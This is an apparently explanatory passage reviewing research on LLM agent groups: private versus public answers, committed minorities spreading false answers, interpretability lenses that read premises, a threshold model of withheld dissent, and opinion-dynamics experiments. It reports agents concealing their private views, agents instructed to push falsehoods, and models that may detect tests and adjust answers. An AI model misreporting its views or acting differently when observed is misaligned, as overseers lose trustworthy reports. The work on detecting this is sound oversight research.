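Huang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. They had ten copies of a model chat about a factual question for 16 rounds. In some runs, they instructed a committed minority of one or three copies to keep asserting the same false answer, and did not mention this in the other agents' prompts. The experiment covered six models and 143 questions. Without a committed minority, 0.6% of agents gave the false answer in private at the end. Among the other agents, that share was 44.8% when one agent pushed the false answer and 60.5% when three did.

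Much of this change did not show in the chat. When three agents pushed the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. The next table sorts their public statements by the private answer that followed.

| Private answer | Public statement | Share of turns with that private answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rejects the false answer | 61.9% |
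| Correct | Hedges or avoids the matter | about 36% |
| Correct | Endorses the false answer | 2.3% |
| False | Endorses the false answer | 34.3% |
| False | Hedges | 21.2% |
| False | Avoids the matter | 36.6% |
| False | Rejects the false answer | 7.4% |

In one conversation, agents discussed where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer was Amsterdam, but three agents kept saying Orchies. An agent called Grace answered "Orchies" in private before and after the second round. In the chat, it noted how many others had named Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy. Someone reading only the chat would probably have counted Grace as undecided.

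Persuasion after an agent spoke does not explain the gap. In 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer after the round, the agent had already given that answer before the round. First and last speakers, who had no message come between their statement and the private answer, hedged or avoided the matter in 54% to 56% of their turns with a false private answer, compared with 57.8% overall. The measured gap may still be slightly too wide, because a judge model labelled the statements and may have missed implied endorsements.

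The agents were also doing more than summarising. In the final round, 58.8% of a sample of agents gave the false answer when asked the original private question. When Huang and colleagues asked the same agents which answer they believed, 53.1% still gave the false one. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made little difference (53.9%), so the agents were not just staying consistent with their own statements. They could also tell the group's view from their own, since 13.7% said that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the correct one as their own.

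Models often adopted a false answer even when they had answered correctly before the discussion. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% correctly beforehand. Of the questions it had answered correctly, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25%, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%. Being in a larger group helped little, if at all. When one agent in a group of ten pushed the false answer, 39.3% of the others ended up with it, compared with 45.6% of agents that faced such a peer alone. That difference could be due to chance.

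An agent's public statement helps predict what it will later answer in private. Some agents spoke first in a round after giving the correct answer in private. Of those that then endorsed the false answer, 27.8% gave it in private after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. Endorsing it may have helped to change their answers, or agents already wavering may have been more likely to endorse it. Either way, the overseer should start asking for private answers early, because about 80% of the eventual private changes had happened by round 4.

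Agents' private answers can shift with a group even when no one is arguing for something false. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had pairs and trios of agents discuss moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Each agent rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) in six rounds, then once more in private with the discussion still in its prompt. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high for agents in groups as for agents working alone. Some of this difference may come from rating the act repeatedly, because agents working alone rated it only once.

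The paper gives no separate figure for how often private ratings differed from public ones. In the one discussion it prints in full, two agents began with public ratings of 2 and 3, and both ended at 6. In private, one gave 7 and the other 6, so neither returned to its original rating.

### Why the experiments point in opposite directions

YS found agents that kept their dissent to themselves, while Huang and colleagues found agents that had privately changed sides. Several differences between the study designs could explain the different results.

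The agents in YS's experiment had little chance to change their private answers, because their prompts contained the assigned view and they answered privately only before the discussion. Huang and colleagues' agents started from the model's existing knowledge and answered privately again after every round, so the experiment could detect changes.

The agents also had different reasons to follow their peers, depending on the topic. A confident statement about a painter's birthplace is some evidence of where he was born, so an agent may accept it in private too. A colleague's support for a return to the office is weaker evidence that the policy is good, but it suggests that objecting might be unwelcome. YS's prompts added a norm with apparent majority support and the goal of fitting in, while Huang and colleagues told agents to speak naturally and had a minority apply the pressure. Huang and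 colleagues see a parallel between their results and human groups, where majorities mainly change what people say in public and persistent minorities mainly change private judgments.

Part of the contrast comes from how the studies count agreement. YS counted a neutral statement as going along with the norm, but Huang and colleagues did not count hedging or silence as endorsing the false answer. In their study, agents with a correct private answer rejected the false answer in 61.9% of turns and endorsed it in 2.3%. A rule like YS's would count every turn without a rejection, about 38%, as going along. Agents in a free chat can also avoid giving any answer, which they can't do in a debate that ends each round with a vote.

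Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues asked for private answers throughout the discussion and still found a lot of withheld dissent, so YS's result is probably not just due to asking too early. Their prompts, like YS's, gave agents a view and a social reason to hide it. A direct test of the remaining explanations would be to ask YS's agents for their own view again after the discussion, or to tell Huang and colleagues' agents to fit in.

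### Reading an unstated premise from the activations

An agent's private answer is still another statement. With an open model, researchers can instead examine the internal activations behind an answer, as Ni and Zou did for agents that had given in to their peers.

The experiment used *two-hop* questions, which require an intermediate fact that nobody states. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify Spain (the *bridge*) and then recall its capital, Madrid. The agent first answers alone. Several scripted peers then all say "Rome", which would be right if the bridge were Italy, and the agent answers again. If it now says "Rome" while its activations still represent Spain, part of the reasoning behind its first answer remains.

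Ni and Zou tested the models only on facts they knew and questions they answered correctly alone. The church question is their illustration, but most of their results come from other kinds of question, because three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals. A more typical question asks for the country where someone was born, with the birth city as the bridge.

Finding the bridge requires a way to translate activations into words. A model processes text in layers, and after the last one it multiplies its activations by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this last step to the activations *h* of an earlier layer, as if the model had already finished:

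scores = *W* · norm(*h*),

where "norm" rescales the numbers as the model itself does before its last step. This can fail if earlier layers store information in a different form from the last one. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, therefore first estimates what the remaining layers would do to *h*:

scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*).

*J* is a table of average effects, calculated over many texts. If raising the third number in the earlier layer by a tiny amount raises the eighth number in the final layer by twice as much on average, the corresponding entry in *J* is 2. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the highest-scoring tokens as ones the model is "poised to verbalize". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method is most informative in the middle layers, and in the late layers its results move closer to the model's output.

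For each agent that gave in, Ni and Zou checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of more than 128,000. They subtracted the rate at which an unrelated control bridge appeared there, and averaged the result over layers chosen in advance. A score of 0.85 means that the bridge's rate was 85 percentage points higher than the control's. In the table, three peers give the wrong answer.

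| Model | Gave in | Bridge with J-lens | Bridge with logit lens | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge with J-lens, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

In the first three models, agents that gave in still represented the bridge of their original answer. Llama agents that gave in barely did so while their earlier answer was visible. The J-lens's advantage depends partly on the cut-off of 100. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, both lenses ranked the bridge above the control, and the J-lens was clearly better only for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama.

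The last two columns address the possibility that the model infers Spain from the agent's first answer, "Madrid", which normally stays in its prompt. Ni and Zou therefore also read the activations in the runs that hid this answer. All four models still represented the bridge, so they could compute it from the question alone while stating their peers' answer.

As the first section reported, hiding the answer made Qwen3.5-4B give in far more often and Llama less often. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma reacted like Qwen3.5-4B, though less strongly. The two versions differed only in the text of the agent's earlier turn, so having "Madrid" there must have helped every model except Llama keep its answer. A developer who shortens prompts by dropping earlier answers might therefore change how stable an agreement is without noticing.

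The agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer more than the control, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models, so on average their activations held both premises. These results don't show that the agents secretly believed their first answer. A model that reads a question about the Sagrada Familia may work out "Spain" whatever it goes on to say, much as a person does before deferring to someone else.

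Ni and Zou also tested whether the original premise could still affect the answer by adding the bridge's direction to the activations of agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely next word in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added a control bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, which is less conclusive. Adding the bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama, but those models may use the bridge in a way that adding a single direction at one point in the prompt doesn't capture.

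A low score proves even less, and even a score near zero cannot show that peers have persuaded an agent. In a further control, a coordinator ordered the agents to state a certain wrong answer whatever they believed, and nearly all complied. They gave that answer because of the order, without being persuaded of it, yet the bridge scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other models. An agent that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer, and then there is no premise to find.

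An overseer also shouldn't replace the agents' votes with what their activations suggest. In free debates among three copies of each model, Ni and Zou compared the most common stated answer with the answer the J-lens favoured. In round 1, the stated answers were at least as accurate in every model (76% against 71% in Qwen3.5-4B, for example). The J-lens did better only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, when many agents switched to answers that no peer had given. The J-lens also requires a model's activations, which most companies that sell access to their models don't provide.

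### Whether the private answer is more authentic

An agent's public and private answers are both responses to prompts that imply an audience. The public prompt describes peers, and the private one implies an overseer who wants to know something. An agent may adapt to the overseer as readily as to its peers, particularly if the question suggests that there is something to confess, so its private answer isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues use private answers only to measure how much the answer changes with the audience, and explicitly decline to treat them as a view into the model's beliefs.

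The wording of the private question can change the result substantially. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemma-4 agents which answer they themselves believed, the share giving the false answer fell from 69.8% to 54.8%, but the same change had almost no effect on Mistral-Small (66.4% and 66.9%). Neither wording is clearly a better measure of what Gemma "really" thinks. Bito and colleagues found that wording also mattered when agents voted on which fruit to display. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted when the prompt said that votes would carry names, but followed its peers much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in a later evaluation. A private question that mentions confidentiality but keeps the evaluation might therefore fail to remove the pressure that makes agents conform.

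Private answers can be useful even if they don't show what an agent really believes. If an agent supports "no fee" in the group but answers "fee" whenever its peers cannot see the reply, its support depends on the audience, and the agreement is not a stable consensus. The overseer should look at the reasons for "fee" before acting. This comparison requires repeating the private question to rule out chance, and checking the answers against those from round 0, since Flash-Lite's group and private answers matched even though both had changed since that round.

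The comparison becomes less reliable if a model infers that it is being tested. If this affects its public and private answers equally, the difference between them may not change, although both could differ from its answers in real use. A private question that looks like a test is a greater danger. The model might repeat its public answer to appear consistent, which would hide its dissent, or invent a disagreement because the question seems to invite one.

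An overseer can reduce this risk by putting the private question into every run, including the ones that do real work, so that its presence doesn't indicate a test. It also helps to promise only what is true. YS told agents that nobody else could see their response, although the experiment recorded it. An overseer can instead truthfully say that the other agents will not see the response.

Models may also suspect a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines whether the J-lens can help detect this, using a model built to study the problem. It measures how well the probability the lens assigns to certain groups of words predicts that model's behaviour. Even if the method works, a low reading on a new model should not reassure an overseer much, because Ni and Zou's J-lens picked up little from agents that were only following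 orders.

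## Calculating whether withheld dissent will lock in a wrong answer

Private answers can reveal withheld dissent, but the overseer also needs to know whether withholding it will lock in a wrong answer. If the two phone agents that found a cancellation fee still answer "fee" in private, one of them may still speak up and persuade the others, but if both have come to accept "no fee", no agent is left to object. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model for calculating which outcome is more likely.

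### What an agent does in each round

The model records only whether each agent's private answer is right and whether its public statement is right. In every round, an agent sees its peers' latest statements and compares the majority among them with its own private answer. If the two match, it states that answer. If they differ, there are two possibilities:

- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, the agent states the majority's answer. It then also adopts that answer in private with probability *a*, the internalization rate.
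- With probability 1 − *c*, the agent states its own answer.

An agent that states its own answer may then reconsider it, with a probability equal to a number *s* (ρ in the paper) times the share of visible statements that disagree with the agent. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

Reconsidering can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. When all visible statements disagree with an agent, it moves from wrong to right with probability *sr*, or from right to wrong with probability *s*(1 − *r*). The difference is the net correction rate:

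γ = *sr* − *s*(1 − *r*) = *s*(2*r* − 1).

### When a correct minority grows

A group can recover from a wrong consensus only if a small correct minority grows. Suppose that 10 agents out of 1,000 privately hold the right answer, as 10 did in the round before, and that *a* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, which gives γ = 0.6. Nearly every agent sees a wrong majority. If *c* = 0.4, the next round goes like this on average:

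1. Four of the 10 state the majority's answer. Two of them also adopt it, so 2 remain right.
2. The other six state the right answer, see only disagreement and reconsider. Of these, 80% stay right, which is 4.8 agents.
3. The six right statements from the round before reach other agents. If each agent reads *q* statements, each statement has about *q* readers, and it makes up 1/*q* of what each of them reads. Each statement therefore prompts one agent on average to reconsider, and 80% of those agents become right, adding another 4.8.

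The minority grows from 10 to 11.6. At *c* = 0.7, the same steps give 3.5 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 8.3, so it shrinks. In general, the three steps multiply the minority by

*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*(1 − *r*)) + (1 − *c*)*sr* = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

This is 1.16 at *c* = 0.4 and 0.83 at *c* = 0.7. It exceeds 1 when (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, that is, when voiced dissent corrects more agents than withholding converts. Solving for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

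*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*) = 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55.

The multiplier shows whether the minority grows but only approximates how fast, because agents react to statements from the previous round. A growing minority was smaller in that round, so it grows more slowly than the multiplier implies. The true growth factor *x* at *c* = 0.4 solves *x*² = 0.68*x* + 0.48, where 0.68 is the share of right agents that stay right and 0.48 is the contribution of the earlier statements. This gives 1.11 instead of 1.16. At *c* = 0.7, where the minority shrinks, the true factor is 0.87 instead of 0.83. The lag does not change *c*\*, because the multiplier and the true factor equal 1 at the same withholding rate.

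Even below *c*\*, recovery may take longer than the debate. With a growth factor of 1.11 per round, a minority of 10% is still below 14% after three rounds.

The formula also shows that a group can recover despite more withholding when its agents internalize their stated answers less. If agents never adopt the answers they state (*a* = 0), *c*\* is 1, and the group can recover at any withholding rate below 100%. Lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.25 raises *c*\* from 0.55 to 0.71, which would be just enough for the group with *c* = 0.7 to recover. But if γ is zero or negative, a small correct minority does not grow even when no agent withholds dissent.

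Even above *c*\*, a group in which everyone is right stays right as long as γ is positive, so whether the group ends up wrong depends on how many agents start with the right answer.

### Estimating the rates from logs

To estimate the rates, Mansuri and colleagues record each agent's public statement in every round and ask for its private answer in a separate call. An agent has an opportunity to dissent when its previous private answer differs from the majority answer it now sees. If it states the majority answer in 60 of 100 such cases, *c* is 0.6. If its new private answer also matches the majority answer in 30 of those 60, *a* is 0.5.

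The method estimates γ by comparing how often agents that see dissent change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, adjusting for how much dissent they see. It then calculates a range of plausible values for *c* − *c*\*, allowing for the tendency of rounds on the same task to resemble each other. In simulated logs with known rates, the method correctly identified whether groups far from *c*\* were above or below it, but it was right only about half the time for groups exactly at *c*\*. If the range includes zero, an overseer should treat the result as undecided.

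Asking for the public and private answers in one reply can make the measured *a* too low. The private answer in such a reply has often not yet moved to the majority, so a case that would count as internalization in separate calls is recorded as withholding alone. The estimate of *c* changes less. If the measured *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while γ stays at 0.6, the calculated *c*\* rises from 0.55 to 0.75, and a group with *c* = 0.7 wrongly appears able to recover.

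The name "withholding" is also somewhat misleading. An agent that reads new evidence, changes its mind and openly says so counts as withholding, because the definition uses its previous private answer. In the models that reason before answering, most cases counted as withholding were roughly like this, since both the visible evidence and the new private answer supported the majority. Public and private answers diverged mainly in GPT-4o-mini and when the prompt included a request for cohesion.

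γ also doesn't measure the effect of dissent alone. GPT-4o-mini's private answers changed even when it saw no dissent, which resembles the instability that a no-peer control detects. When the researchers tested for an effect of dissent by shuffling the amounts of it in the logs, they found in only a minority of settings that agents reconsidered more when they saw more dissent.

### The hidden-profile task

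Testing the model requires groups that start with a wrong majority but could find the right answer by talking. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus created such a situation for human groups in 1985. In a *hidden-profile task*, the facts known to every member favour a wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are divided among the members.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading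 for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

People find such tasks hard too. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when some members lacked some of the facts than when all members had all of them.

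Li and colleagues collected 65 of these tasks in a benchmark called HiddenBench and tested 15 models. Groups with the facts divided among their agents averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they had not shared them with each other.

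### What happened when agents withheld less

Mansuri and colleagues built a simpler version, in which five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. All findings are positive and count equally, so the candidate with more findings is better. The shared briefing lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Ordinary agents also each hold one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so they see the weaker candidate ahead by 4 to 3. "Informed" agents hold four private findings for the stronger candidate instead of two, so they see that candidate ahead by 5 to 4. The researchers include between zero and three informed agents to control how many start out favoring the stronger candidate.

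The agents then had three rounds. In each round, they stated a choice and could share one private finding. Nine models did this under three conditions. In the first, agents were told to answer honestly even if they contradicted everyone else. In the second, they got no added instruction. In the third, they were told that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them on cohesion.

Agents withheld dissent more under the cohesion instruction than under the honesty instruction. The researchers measured the gain from discussion as the accuracy of the final majority minus the accuracy of the vote before discussion. The gain shrank as *c* rose further above *c*\*, as the model predicts. This pattern held even when they measured the rates on one half of the tasks and the gain on the other.

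The models that reason by default withheld less than the others, but they internalized so much that they stayed above *c*\* under all three instructions. When the researchers turned reasoning off in six of these models, or down to the lowest available setting, withholding did not change in a consistent direction. Internalization fell or stayed the same, and net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six.

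The result seems to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning halved conformity to a wrong majority, but their models had answered each question correctly alone and could work out the answer again. On the hiring panel, most agents' own facts favour the wrong candidate, so reasoning about those facts can strengthen their support for that candidate. Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini used the shared findings less well than the reasoning models did, but its groups more often shared enough to identify the right candidate and gained more from discussion.

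*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that reasoning did not keep agents independent on MMLU questions either. After debate, the correlation among five agents was 0.983 with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and 0.911 with Qwen2.5-7B, which does not reason first. But these are different models, and the reasoning one was far more accurate alone (87.2% against 55.6%), so reasoning may not be the only cause of the higher correlation. An overseer considering turning reasoning off should compare the accuracy of the final answers with and without it on similar tasks, not the gain from discussion, because a larger gain can follow a less accurate first vote.

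To test whether withholding dissent itself reduces the gain, Mansuri and colleagues fixed *c* in runs with four models on the hiring tasks and HiddenBench. For *c* = 1, software replaced each public answer with the majority the agent saw, and the gain nearly disappeared. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the software made the agents repeat the majority whose accuracy was being measured. The *c* = 0 test was more informative. The software published each agent's private answer, and the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so there was little withheld dissent to reveal.

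The gain also fell as *c* − *c*\* grew on HiddenBench and on MedEInst, a set of medical cases in which one crucial finding changes the diagnosis. The relation was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents answer questions by combining facts from several documents.

Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option and gives its holder a clear reason to object. They withheld most on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral and even the crucial one is weak compared with the shared case description. The choice of benchmark affected withholding about as much as the instruction did. A high *c* may therefore mean that agents have weak evidence, which telling them to be honest does not improve.

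### Where the calculation can fail

The most doubtful assumption is that agents who reconsider tend to move toward the right answer. In the urn model from *Debate or Vote*, average belief in the right answer does not change, so γ is zero and *c*\* is too. Any withholding combined with internalization then shrinks a small correct minority. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, most groups changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so their γ may well have been negative.

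Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, also found that in public logs from four models, messages supporting the right answer had about as much influence as messages supporting the wrong one. In separate experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, groups in which 75% of agents started out right reached the right answer in only 28% to 45% of runs. The wording of the claims had pushed agents towards the wrong answer before they read any messages. The withholding model has no term for this push, so it can make a correct majority look safer than it is.

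Assuming only two alternatives tends to make the model too pessimistic. With more options, wrong agents may split among several answers, so the right answer can lead with fewer votes. In that case, the overseer must find the most common answer before sorting answers into right and wrong. Otherwise, three agents with three different wrong answers would look like a majority that agreed on one wrong answer.

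The derivation also assumes a large group in which each agent reads a random sample of its peers. A group of five cannot have a minority of 1%, and chance can decide its outcome on either side of *c*\*. The insurance group fits these assumptions even less well, because its agents spoke in turn and the first speaker influenced all the others. If each agent reads only one peer, there is no threshold, because a single right statement is then the entire majority that the agent sees.

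Mansuri and colleagues simulated discussions with the estimated rates. The model fitted groups that started with a correct majority but underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when private clues became public, a process the model leaves out. So a group above *c*\* can still recover if someone reveals a decisive fact, such as the later clause in the gym contract.

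An overseer can measure *c* and *a* during real work by comparing answers with the visible majority, but estimating γ requires knowing which answers are right. The overseer therefore has to estimate γ on test questions with known answers and assume the estimate holds for real work. On the MuSiQue benchmark, γ was negative in every setting, which put *c*\* at zero, but discussion still improved accuracy, perhaps because wrong answers were scattered and shared documents stayed visible. A *c*\* calculated from hiring tasks may therefore be a poor guide to contract tasks.

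## Adding dissenters, changing the start and changing the group's size

Mansuri and colleagues' model predicts from measured rates whether a group can abandon a wrong answer. An overseer can also test this directly by disturbing a settled group and seeing whether its answer changes. The overseer can add a few agents that keep arguing for another answer, restart the group from different opening positions, or make the group larger or smaller.

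If a group keeps answering "no fee" through all of these changes, its answer is robust, but it may still be wrong. It may have lasted because the contract waives the fee in a clause the agents can point to. The agents may instead share the model's bias towards "no fee", whatever the contract says. Or each agent may follow the majority, in which case "fee" would have lasted just as well if most agents had started with it.

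### Inserting agents that never change their answer

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested how firmly a population holds on to an arbitrary choice by adding a *committed minority*, agents that keep giving one answer whatever the others say.

The agents played a *naming game*, usually in a population of 24 copies of one model. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed its last few encounters but did not mention a wider population. The populations settled on a single letter even though no letter was better than another and nobody asked for general agreement. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds.

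The researchers then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. They filled every agent's memory with successful encounters that used one letter, and introduced committed agents that always chose the other. With too few of these agents, the population ended in a mixed state. Once the share of committed agents reached a tipping point, everyone switched to their letter.

That tipping point ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B, which was a single agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama-2-70b. An experiment with people in a similar game found a threshold of about 25%.

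The tipping point also depended on which letter the population had agreed on. Populations starting from scratch were more likely to settle on one of the two letters, the "strong" one, and overturning agreement on it took more committed agents. With Llama-3.1-70B, populations that had agreed on the weak letter abandoned it without any committed agents, even though every agent remembered only successes with it.

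Questioning the agents one at a time would not have revealed this weakness, because a Llama-3.1 agent showed no clear preference on its first move, choosing M 50.8% of the time. The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of cases, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next in only 45.1%.

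An overseer who wants to measure a tipping point needs repeated runs, because a single switch may be due to chance. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) tests each share of committed agents 200 times to find the smallest share that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs. It then repeats the search in the opposite direction, starting from the other convention. Where agents can talk only to their neighbours in a network, it also compares committed agents in well-connected, poorly connected and random positions. A group of five allows much less precision, since one committed agent is already 20% of the group, but testing both directions is just as useful there. If one committed agent can turn "fee" into "no fee" but three cannot do the reverse, the group is biased towards "no fee" or has better reasons for it.

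Committed agents can also break up an agreement without winning anyone over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn hardly moved the population's average opinion, but it often prevented consensus.

| Model | Runs with consensus, no stubborn agents | Runs with consensus, 10% stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
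| Gemma-2 | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Mistral | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama | 100% | 0% |

One likely reason for the difference is that the naming game rewards agents for matching each other, so a split population keeps losing points until one letter wins. Agents that discuss whether a claim is true can stay divided without losing points. The kind of question matters too. YS's lone dissenter rarely started a cascade against a workplace norm, while Huang and colleagues' committed agents spread a false fact widely.

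An overseer should therefore record whether the other agents kept their answer, switched or split, and leave the committed agents out of the count. A system that reports only the majority answer would not show that the original agreement had broken into a 6 to 4 split.

### Restarting from different opening positions

A restart test discards the old debate and gives the agents new opening positions, for example by reversing a 4 to 1 split. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, compared such debates with the *DeGroot model*, a classic account of how opinions spread. In that model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, they all end with the same opinion:

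final opinion = Σ π*ₖ* × (opening opinion of person *k*),

where the weights π*ₖ* add up to 1 and reflect how central each person is in the network. Suppose 20 equally central people rate a proposal from 0 (against) to 1 (for). If 15 of them start at 1 and five at 0, they all end at 0.75. With the opening positions reversed, they end at 0.25.

Yazici and colleagues had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash exchange statements with their neighbours for 80 rounds, on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent's prompt set its starting position (for, neutral or against) and how much weight it should give its own opinion. A second model scored every statement.

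The agents usually converged. In the bitcoin debates, the standard deviation of their scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, shrinking by roughly the same proportion each round. The DeGroot model predicted the speed well. According to the model, disagreement halves every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds,

where λ₂ is a number calculated from the network and the weights, and is generally closer to zero when the agents are better connected. Disagreement halves in about 3 rounds when λ₂ is 0.8 and in about 14 when it is 0.95.

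But the model's forecasts of whether the agents would finish for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Yazici and colleagues ran 150 further debates in which a large majority of agents started on one side. When most agents started against bitcoin, they tended to stay against it, but when most started in favour, they could still turn against it. On veganism, the agents drifted towards approval.

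If debates that start from opposite majorities end with the same opinion, the opening positions can't explain the result, so it must come from what the debates share, which is the topic, the instructions and the model. Here, the agents had no new documents and no answer to work out, so the endpoint mostly reflects the model's *prior*, the view it tends towards before reading its peers' messages. The discussion led the agents to agree but had little effect on which opinion they agreed on. An overseer could probably have learned as much by asking one copy of the model for its opinion several times, without assigning it a position.

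An endpoint that doesn't depend on the agents' starting positions is not always a fault. Agents told to start with "91 is prime" should still end with "not prime", because their prior includes enough arithmetic to find the factor 7. The agents in the bitcoin debates also had little reason to defer to opening positions that a prompt had assigned at random. When the start doesn't affect the endpoint, plain conformity can't be the main cause, but the prior that determines the endpoint can be knowledge or prejudice.

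In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. In one set of runs, 90 agents started out strongly disagreeing and 10 strongly agreeing. Gemma 3-4B populations kept almost exactly this split through 100 rounds of one-to-one debates, and they kept a 50 to 50 split just as closely. The opinions lasted because the agents hardly reacted to each other.

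Gemma's apparently stable split depended on agents not being told how their neighbours' opinions were distributed. When Cau and colleagues gave each agent this information, Gemma agents began to change their opinions, to an extent that depended on the network. If agents were linked only to those with the opposite opinion, the positive minority of 10 grew substantially. In networks with more links between like-minded agents, the negative majority persisted.

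Llama-3.2-3B drifted towards agreeing that the ship was the same. With the extra information, a minority of 10 agents with the positive opinion grew until "agree" was the leading opinion in every network except the one that linked only like-minded agents. Following the majority can hardly explain this, since 90 agents started on the other side. Cau and colleagues made the positive opinion the minority view because earlier research suggested that agents accept positive opinions more readily.

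A restart should reverse the question's wording as well as the agents' opening positions. For example, an overseer can ask whether the customer "may cancel without a fee" in half of the runs and whether the customer "owes a fee" in the other half. If the agents favour "yes" to both questions, they are reacting to the wording rather than the contract.

### Measuring how strongly agents follow a majority

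De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured conformity with a single number. They had agents choose between two meaningless opinions, "k" and "z", and started each group with an even split. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others with their opinions and chose which opinion to support. They randomly swapped the two names during the run so that any preference for one letter would cancel out.

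Let *m* be the average opinion, counting each supporter of the first option as +1 and each supporter of the second as −1. A 60 to 40 split gives *m* = 0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P = (1 + tanh(β*m*)) / 2.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The *majority force* β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large, it joins even the slimmest majority.

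Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option. With β = 0.9, the next agent has a 58.9% chance of choosing that option, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 1.5, the chance is 64.6%, so the majority tends to grow.

To find where this stops, note that an agent's average choice is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(β*m*). A large group stops drifting when this matches its current average:

*m* = tanh(β*m*).

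For β = 0.9, the only solution of *m* = tanh(β*m*) is *m* = 0. Starting from 0.5 and applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.42, 0.36, 0.32 and so on toward zero. For β = 1.5, zero is still a solution, but it is unstable, so small departures from it grow. Starting from 0.1 gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and eventually about 0.86, while starting from −0.1 leads to about −0.86. The change happens at β = 1 because the curve tanh(β*m*) has a slope of β at zero and, for positive *m*, can rise above the line *m* only if that slope exceeds 1.

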